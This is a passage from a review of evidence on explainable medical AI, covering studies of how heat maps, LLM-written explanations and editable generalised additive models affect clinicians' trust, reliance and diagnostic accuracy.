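The model's estimate substantially reduced errors. Adding the explanation raised confidence by a statistically significant amount, but its effects on error, agreement and trust were not significant. Trust fell, though not significantly, whereas Nicolson and colleagues had predicted that explanations would raise trust, which would increase reliance and so improve the estimates.

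To measure reliance on a numerical estimate, they used the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 24 weeks, the model estimates 28, and the sonographer settles on 27. The weight is 3/4, because the sonographer moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average weight was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, but chance could easily explain the difference.

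This measure does not show whether clinicians were right to move towards the model's estimate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore called reliance appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which again was not a significant change.

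The individual results varied much more. Six clinicians had smaller errors when they saw explanations, two of them by 7.1 days. The other four had larger errors, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. A clinician whose error rose by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the model's predictions, so they stopped revealing them. One of the two who improved most said that the explanations had increased their trust and understanding.

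Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). This is more encouraging than the beer review experiment, where people liked adaptive explanations that did not make them more accurate. However, Nicolson and colleagues asked about helpfulness only after the third stage. Nothing they knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use the result to decide in advance who should see explanations.

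The study had only ten participants, too few to estimate the average effect reliably, and the fixed order of stages raises the same doubt as in the melanoma study. The differences between individuals are also uncertain, because people's errors would have changed somewhat between the second and third stages even without explanations, and the study had no control group without explanations to measure that change.

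The task was also unusual because sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and they had no training in judging age by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, lower than theirs at any stage, so they had good reason to defer to it. Explanations that highlighted a patch of skull may have been of little use to people accustomed to measurements. One sonographer complained that the highlighted regions often had nothing to do with the image.

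### More explanation without more trust

Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast-imaging study of 28 clinicians in which more detailed explanations had no significant effect on trust. If explanations built trust by supplying information, the added detail should have increased it. The clinicians saw the AI's confidence scores first, then maps locating the tumour, and finally more elaborate maps combined with confidence scores. They found the more detailed versions harder to understand, and were less accurate with them than with the simplest version of the advice.

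The study is useful because it measured trust, understanding and accuracy together. However, its steps changed several things at once, so it is difficult to tell whether the maps, the combination or the amount of information caused the harm. The result is still a reason not to add explanations to a screen on the assumption that doctors can ignore what they do not need.

Clinicians' preferences can also be a poor guide to safety. In another study in the same review, 10 clinicians preferred SHAP scores to the other formats in 58% of cases. But the researchers had deliberately included some wrong AI answers, and the clinicians followed these 86% of the time, including when they were shown SHAP scores. The percentages are rough with only 10 clinicians, but this is substantial overreliance, which a favourable rating would not reveal.

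In some studies, doctors' trust did depend on how well the AI performed. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used different types of explanation for cancer staging (working out how far a cancer has spread). One type let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI rose when the explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed an error. This is closer to warranted trust than a general rise in confidence would be. The type that produced the most trust fitted clinical reasoning well but took more mental effort. Interviews cannot show whether the explanations led to better staging.

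Much of the evidence that explanations increase doctors' trust comes from asking doctors whether explanations do so. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, an earlier review, found a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies. One of the studies it covers asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust, and another found that 70% of pathologists agreed that they did. These answers show what doctors think of explanations, but they are weak evidence about whether doctors would trust a good model more than a bad one.

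Doctors may also overestimate how well they understand AI output. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists rated their understanding of six types of output and then answered questions that tested it. Their ratings were often too high. A doctor who confidently misreads a heat map may be more likely to make a mistake than one who finds it baffling and ignores it.

### What a count of positive studies hides

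The review by Ud Din and colleagues seems at first to contradict most of these results. For each outcome, they took the studies that measured it and counted how many explicitly found a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in the clinic | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
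| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust improved in 73% of the studies that measured it, and decisions improved in 68% of those that measured them. But the studies of decisions could compare explainable AI with either AI without explanations or no AI at all. The neurosurgeon study counts as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. The AI's predictions without explanations accounted for 5.2 of those 6 points, and the further gain from heat maps was not significant. A study can therefore count as evidence for explanations even when they contributed nothing, if the AI itself was useful.

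A count also gives a study of five doctors the same weight as a study of a hundred. The median study in the review had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. Small studies produce large effects by chance more often than big ones, and researchers may be more inclined to publish a favorable result than a null one. Haag's meta-analysis avoids part of the problem by giving more weight to precise estimates and separating the two baselines.

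Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias. As the review describes them, none found that adding explanations to an AI's advice made doctors more accurate. Heat maps did not significantly help the neurosurgeons, the breast-imaging clinicians did worse with more detail, and the emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses. Four others mainly reported how doctors rated or understood the explanations. The eighth compared counterfactual images with LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, and its 118 participants were not medical experts.

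In the last of these studies, counterfactual images scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ud Din and colleagues rely on this study when they suggest that examples and concepts work better than heat maps. The suggestion is plausible, since comparing cases is a familiar part of diagnosis, but the supporting evidence from doctors is limited. In one study, seeing similar past cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8% to 80.9%. For prostate MRI, 10 radiologists rated heat maps poorly because the maps marked the wrong places, while 7 radiologists in a different study responded well to interactive explanations based on concepts. The two groups used different systems, so the type of explanation may not explain the difference. In Prinster and Mahmood's much larger experiment, physicians did worse with typical examples than with marked regions when the AI was right.

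Safety was tested least and had the least favourable results. Both positive results came from designs that made doctors weigh alternatives. One came from the study of similar past cases, and the other from a study that showed 10 clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In another study, explanations based on concepts and prototypes made six clinicians more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

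## Explanations written by language models

If a heat map for "pneumonia" covers the patient's collarbone, a radiologist can see that something is wrong. Written explanations seldom contain such an obvious warning. A language model can write fluent, relevant sentences in support of almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one. To explain a separate diagnostic model, some developers give a language model the image and the diagnosis and ask why the diagnosis fits. Most moles are a little irregular and most X-rays contain some shadow, so the language model can usually find a feature to cite in support.

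An explanation written by a language model may not describe how the AI reached its answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed. It could still help a doctor if it were more convincing when the AI was right than when it was wrong. In the earlier X-ray example, that difference let the doctor do better than the AI alone. If fluent writing made every explanation convincing, the doctor would accept every answer and be right only as often as the AI.

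### Laypeople and physicians judging skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested written explanations on laypeople and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without advice from an AI that was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others got an explanation: a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few sentences by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

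| Type of advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's summary of the published paper, gives the same figures for written explanations, rounded to 13 and 21. Columbia DBMI is the lead researcher's department.

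The types of advice that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging it. They still produced the highest average accuracy, because the AI was right on ten of the twelve photographs, but the differences between the four averages were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, written explanations did more harm than a bare answer, and this difference was statistically significant.

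GPT-4V rarely invented anything. In one case, the AI mistook an abnormal-looking but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that its two halves did not match. Such asymmetry is a textbook sign of melanoma, and a layperson could see some in this mole. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have done less harm.

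The quality of the text made little difference to how people used it. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people were about 12 points more accurate with text than with heat maps and about 9 points more accurate than with similar images. Accepting the poor explanation helped them in these cases because the AI's answer was correct. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT report on the published paper, Zewe adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

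In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition, with no patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points and a written explanation by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of the four types of advice. But only about 38 physicians saw each type, and the 95% interval for the difference between these two gains runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

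Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice. In Zewe's report, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for it, because it was already so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. If people switched to the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where they disagreed with it, whether it was right or wrong, those who started with lower accuracy would lose fewer percentage points when the AI was wrong.

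| Accuracy alone | Change when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, like the laypeople | +12 points | −28 points |
| 11.5%, like the physicians | +35 points | −5 points |

Someone who is right 70% of the time can lose a lot of accuracy by switching to wrong answers, but a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another loses none, even if the AI misled them. To measure resistance to wrong AI advice, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

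Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who seemed to defer to the AI more. The share of "deferential" participants, those who were right only on images where the AI was right, was about 7 points higher among students. But this measure partly reflects skill, because a student who would have missed the other images anyway also counts as deferential. That could also explain why deferential laypeople were less accurate on their own (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest).

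Written explanations did have one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist. The correlation is a rough estimate, though, because the group included so few physicians.

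In both experiments, half of the participants saw the AI's advice before giving their own answer. This did not affect the accuracy of their final answers, but it seemed to make them more deferential, which fits the earlier evidence for making people think before they see advice. The largest increase in deference, 19 points, was among physicians who saw written explanations. That amounts to about four people, because the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of advice and order, with about 19 in each. Columbia DBMI nevertheless presents the increase as a weak point in the physicians' resistance.

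### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists did much better with written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, either a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

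| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a simple diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). GPT-4's simple diagnoses averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case or briefly explained the diagnosis. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, so the comparison is partly between short and long text.

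A bigger problem is that GPT-4 sometimes gave different diagnoses in different formats. One case described a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye. The step-by-step answer included this diagnosis, but the list of five possible diagnoses did not. Radiologists who saw the list therefore got worse advice as well as a different format.

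GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step explanations and on 15 with a simple diagnosis. That one-case difference would account for 5 of the 7.2 points if every radiologist who saw the right advice on that case answered correctly and every radiologist who saw the wrong advice answered incorrectly. The real contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have known the answer or rejected the advice.

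The researchers tried to separate the effect of format from that of correctness in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, step-by-step explanations still outperformed simple diagnoses (P = 0.016). But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. On these cases, radiologists who saw the list were slightly more accurate (95.8%) than those who saw step-by-step explanations (94.0%). The researchers object that this check discards the cases where advice made the most difference. Scores above 90% also leave little room for improvement. It is therefore possible but unproven that the step-by-step format itself helps.

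One study argues that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, but its figures on how often they followed the advice give this little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it about 30% of the time with a step-by-step explanation and between 25% and 31% of the time with a simple diagnosis. The two formats differed most clearly when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty. Radiologists accepted these diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was step-by-step and 81.2% of the time when it was short. The step-by-step explanations therefore seem to have persuaded radiologists more than they helped them check the diagnosis. This persuasion still improved their accuracy, because GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

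The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. A list may make doctors less likely to consider diseases that are not on it, although two of the small studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review suggested that weighing alternatives protects doctors from an AI's errors. Comparing these rates across formats requires caution because GPT-4 did not always make the same errors in each format, and some errors may have been harder to spot.

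### How the net effect depends on the model's accuracy

If explanations help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, their average effect depends on how often it is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both effects in an experiment where 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *g* the gain when it is right and *h* the harm when it is wrong, then

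$$\text{net effect}=a\,g-(1-a)\,h$$

The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the net effect was

$$0.73\times6.3-0.27\times4.9=4.6-1.3=3.3\text{ points}$$

The net effect is zero when the AI's accuracy, *a*, equals *h*/(*g* + *h*), which here is 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. With any AI more accurate than that, explanations would improve the students' average, even though they made the students worse at rejecting errors.

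The exact figures are uncertain. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the same work by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The net effect would then be only 1.9 points, and the AI would have to be correct about 52% of the time for explanations to break even.

The same calculation works for the laypeople judging moles. Compared with an answer alone, written explanations raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Explanations would therefore raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. This assumes that *g* and *h* don't change with the AI's accuracy, which is doubtful because people who kept seeing an AI make mistakes might stop believing its explanations.

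Explanations can also improve average accuracy while causing serious errors. If they prevented ten false alarms about harmless moles and caused one missed melanoma, accuracy would rise, but few dermatologists would welcome the change. A hospital would need to know which errors the explanations caused and how serious they were.

Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI gave explanations, students treated it as if it were 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong, while overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall. Expertise may still help people spot the AI's errors, but competent students have more right answers to lose when they miss an error, and those who are unsure of their answers may give them up more readily.

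*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable balance in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it. If correct explanations add nothing, then *g* is zero and explanations would not be worthwhile at any accuracy below 100%. However, a trial of this size could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

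### Text that people like

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared written explanations with heat maps for chest X-rays. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students judged 80 X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. They believed they were working with four different AIs, but the same model made all the predictions.

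The participants liked the text best and the heat maps least, ranking them below no explanation. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. But their own accuracy, averaged over all the X-rays, did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2% less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3% less accurate with text than with both.

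Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be mostly correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it describes a shadow on the lung accurately but attributes it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was relatively accurate, text explanations made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. To avoid being misled, a doctor therefore has to ask whether the same signs would fit another disease, as well as checking each statement against the X-ray.

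Text and heat maps together worked best when a good explanation came with a right answer or a poor explanation with a wrong one. People were then 6.3% more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1% more accurate than with text alone. Perhaps a heat map that highlights the wrong place makes readers doubt a fluent text. Developers cannot ensure that explanations and answers pair up this way without knowing which answers are wrong. When a good explanation came with a wrong answer, or a poor one with a right answer, heat maps alone made people less accurate than no explanation did, and the combination probably did too.

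### Text that is meant to persuade

If fluent text works by persuasion, more persuasive text should make people follow an AI more often. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 laypeople in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, moderately persuasive or extremely persuasive.

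None of the explanations made a detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with a prediction alone, and much of the increase came on items where the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion seemed to deter some people from following it. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they had a prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% when the text was persuasive, though this difference could be due to chance.

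Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Berger and colleagues had suggested that explanations need such feedback to be useful, so the result counts somewhat against their idea. But 20 items may be too few for people to learn which explanations to believe, particularly if explanations for right and wrong answers read alike.

People can also find advice persuasive because two sources seem to agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not those two verdicts agreed.

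| Separate verdicts | What people did | Overall verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw that the separate verdicts agreed, they followed the advice more often, although agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. People may have treated the verdicts as independent opinions, but both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A doctor might make a similar error with an AI that reads a patient's scan and blood tests separately and reports that both suggest cancer.

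Written explanations, which the researchers varied separately, raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

Compared with simpler advice, text explanations raised radiologists' accuracy by 7.2 points, with an interval that starts at 0.3. They lowered primary care physicians' accuracy by 8.1 points, with an interval that extends to a gain of 4.4. These results conflict less than they appear to, because both are compatible with a true benefit of 1 to 4 points, which is not far from Haag's small pooled estimate.

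Real differences are also likely, because some users can check more of a text than others. A layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border can see that it does, but may not know how irregular harmless moles can be. A radiologist who reads that liver masses and a mass in a blind eye suggest melanoma can check the scan and knows which other diseases would produce those signs. If this ability to check matters, explanations should help most when readers know enough to judge the reasoning but had not thought of the diagnosis themselves.

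The tasks may matter as much as the readers. The mole experiment had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the AI's answer was left with the other one. In open-ended diagnosis, just naming an overlooked disease can help a great deal, leaving less for an explanation to add. That may be why predictions without explanations helped the primary care physicians so much.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving laypeople, students and specialists the same cases and AI diagnoses, and varying only the text. Participants would record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the AI would be wrong often enough to show how participants respond to its errors. The laypeople in the mole experiment each saw only two wrong answers.

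Most of these experiments also used language models that are now old. GPT-4 and GPT-4V date from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, while Kayser and colleagues trained a small model of their own on radiology reports. The most recent model, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025, but the people in that experiment used it to judge cars. Marusich and colleagues generated the same kinds of explanation with newer models and found the text similar enough that they do not expect people to respond very differently. That is a reasonable guess about the effect of style, but a more accurate model would still change the balance of benefit and harm. Its explanations would support right answers more often, but doctors who got used to it being right might check it less.

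People in these experiments could not question the AI as they can a chatbot. A doctor who doubted a diagnosis of melanoma could ask a chatbot which features count against it, or what else would explain the mole's shape. The answers might supply the evidence that a one-sided explanation leaves out, or they might be just as persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right.

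## Doctors checking which features and labels a model uses

In the experiments so far, doctors judged a finished model's advice one patient at a time. They can also inspect the model before a hospital uses it, when they have more time and one correction can protect many patients.

Doctors had less to check in early medical AI because its rules came from doctors. To build an expert system, developers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used such rules to recommend antibiotics. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) reports that expert systems usually needed so many rules that in practice the sets were incomplete and the programs performed poorly. With machine learning, an algorithm finds the rules in data and doctors only have to check them, provided the rules are in a form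 they can read.

### Models made of curves

A generalised additive model (GAM) has such a form. It adds up one curve per feature, and sometimes a few terms for pairs of features. If *p* is the patient's risk, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the outcome happens to the chance that it does not. The intercept β₀ sets the baseline. The curve *fⱼ* shows how much each value of feature *j* adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, and *fᵢⱼ* does the same for each combination of values of features *i* and *j*. A doctor can read *fⱼ* as an ordinary graph and *fᵢⱼ* as a coloured grid.

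An algorithm finds the shape of each curve. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the paper that made GAMs well known in medical AI, used an algorithm called boosting, as does *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper on ground movement in earthquakes. The program starts with no curves. Over many rounds, it fits small decision trees to the remaining errors and adds each tree's output to the curve of the feature that tree used.

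Finally, the program shifts every curve so that its average over the training data is zero. Otherwise, it could raise the age curve by one point and lower the blood pressure curve by one point without changing any prediction. After the shift, a score above zero always means more risk than average, and a doctor can delete a curve without raising or lowering everyone's predicted risk.

Rudin recommends interpretable models, including GAMs. A GAM's curves show exactly how it makes predictions because the curves are the model, so the doctor can concentrate on whether the patterns make medical sense.

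### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. But another method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

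Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia did die less often than other patients. They usually went straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues attribute their lower death rate to the effectiveness of this treatment. A hospital that sent them home because of this pattern would have taken away the treatment that produced it.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing about asthma. They knew ways to correct this, such as retraining without the patients who had asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get prompt treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

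Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on one of the project's data sets. The data set covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, and had 46 features for each patient. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten pairs of features | 0.858 |

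The differences are small, but the readable models were no less accurate. The GAM also learned the asthma pattern again and showed it in a graph that anyone could see and correct.

Other graphs led to questions that nobody had asked in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered zero, which was the value for 91% of patients. Patients with no measurement of blood urea had a lower risk, which suggests that doctors did not order the test for people who looked well.

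Larger models are harder for doctors to check. Caruana and colleagues also built a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to read every graph. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by how much each one adds to a particular patient's risk. This makes checking manageable, but doctors may not discover a harmful pattern until they see a patient whose predicted risk it strongly affects.

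### What deleting a term does

Suppose that all the other terms for a pneumonia patient add up to log-odds of −2.0, and that the asthma term is −0.5. (These numbers are invented.) Converting the log-odds to risks gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2.0}}=11.9\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{2.5}}=7.6\%$$

Asthma therefore lowers the patient's predicted risk from 11.9% to 7.6%. If the hospital admits everyone above 10%, it would send this patient home because of the asthma. Deleting the asthma term returns the predicted risk to 11.9%, and the hospital admits the patient.

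But 11.9% is only the prediction for a similar patient without asthma. The risk for a patient with asthma who does not get intensive care could be 20% or 30%, and doctors can't estimate this risk from the data if nearly all patients with asthma got intensive care. A doctor could redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, as Caruana and colleagues suggest, but would have to guess by how much. Withholding intensive care from some patients to find out would usually be unethical.

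Deleting the asthma term from a trained model is different from deleting the asthma column and retraining. The pneumonia data also record wheezing, which is common in asthma. A model retrained without asthma may predict a lower risk for patients who wheeze, because some of them have asthma and asthma patients had good results. If the new wheezing term were −0.3, a patient with asthma who wheezed would have log-odds of −2.3 and a predicted risk of 9.1%, and the hospital would again send the patient home. Worse, it would do the same with patients who wheezed for other reasons. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves change whenever someone adds or removes a correlated feature and retrains.

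It is usually better to leave asthma in the data during training, so that its term absorbs as much of the effect as possible, and then delete the term without retraining. Related features may still carry part of the effect, so a doctor who deletes the asthma term should also look at the graphs for wheezing and chronic lung disease.

An ordinary accuracy test cannot confirm that such a repair was right. The patients with asthma in the test data also went to intensive care, so a model that predicts low risk for them will score better on them than the repaired one. Caruana (2017) illustrated this in a talk with an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He said it was still not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

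### What doctors changed when they could edit a model

Editing a GAM used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets a doctor select part of a curve on the screen and flatten, smooth or delete it, or make it rise steadily. The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy for everyone and for smaller groups, and keeps a record of the edits so that others can undo them.

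A physician on the research team used it on a model that predicted which children in a hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was built from the records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. The table shows some of the physician's decisions.

| What the curve showed | What the physician did |
|---|---|
| A peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F, above the risk at 95°F | Removed the peak, since nothing in physiology explains it |
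| A dip in risk between 103°F and 104°F | Flattened it, suspecting that doctors delay treatment to see whether fever medicine works |
| Falling risk at extremely low breathing rates | Kept the risk level |
| Falling risk at very low blood pressure | Raised the risk, accepting some false alarms |
| A jump in risk at very high blood pressure, where most readings are probably errors | Left it alone, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case |

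Several of these edits reflect a preference as well as medical knowledge. The physician preferred treating healthy children to missing sick ones. Wang, Kale and colleagues point out that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, where the same odd curve might need the opposite edit.

The team also edited a model trained on the pneumonia data. Its predicted risk dropped steeply after the age of 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger, so the team raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. The edit affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. It reduced accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients, both survivors whom the model now wrongly classed as likely to die. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging an edit that affects such a rare group. The tool also showed that the edit mostly affected women, because more women reach that age.

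They then deleted the asthma term and described this as a cautious first step, because the true risk might be higher than average.

This is good evidence that doctors can find and change patterns they consider dangerous, but it does not show that patients benefit. The physicians belonged to the research team, and nobody compared the original and edited models on later patients. When the paper appeared, a large hospital was planning to adapt the sepsis model for use.

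People looking at the same curve may also disagree about it. Wang, Kale and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan repayment model that predicted people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, since people without debt may have no experience of borrowing. Two of those five changed it anyway, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another left it, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that the tool would let anyone "add whatever relationship they want".

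### Asking many doctors about each rule

Relying on one editor is risky, so Gennatas and colleagues designed expert-augmented machine learning, which combines the judgments of several. It begins with RuleFit, an algorithm that trains many small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into an if-then rule. A second step gives each rule a weight and drops most rules by setting their weights to zero. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives a sample rule for heart disease, in which being over 60 and having two test findings adds 1.2 to the risk score. It also warns that such rules can mislead if they capture accidental patterns in the data.

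The data came from 24,508 patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, and the model predicted who would die in hospital. RuleFit kept 126 rules. Fifteen clinicians were shown each rule as a description of a group of patients, with the group's typical values for age, heart rate and so on next to those of all patients. They rated the group's risk on a five-point scale without seeing how many of its members had died. This took 41 minutes on average, far less than reading thousands of records would have taken.

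The researchers ranked the rules by actual death rate and by the clinicians' ratings. The two rankings broadly agreed, and the researchers found two faults in the data by examining the rules whose ranks differed most.

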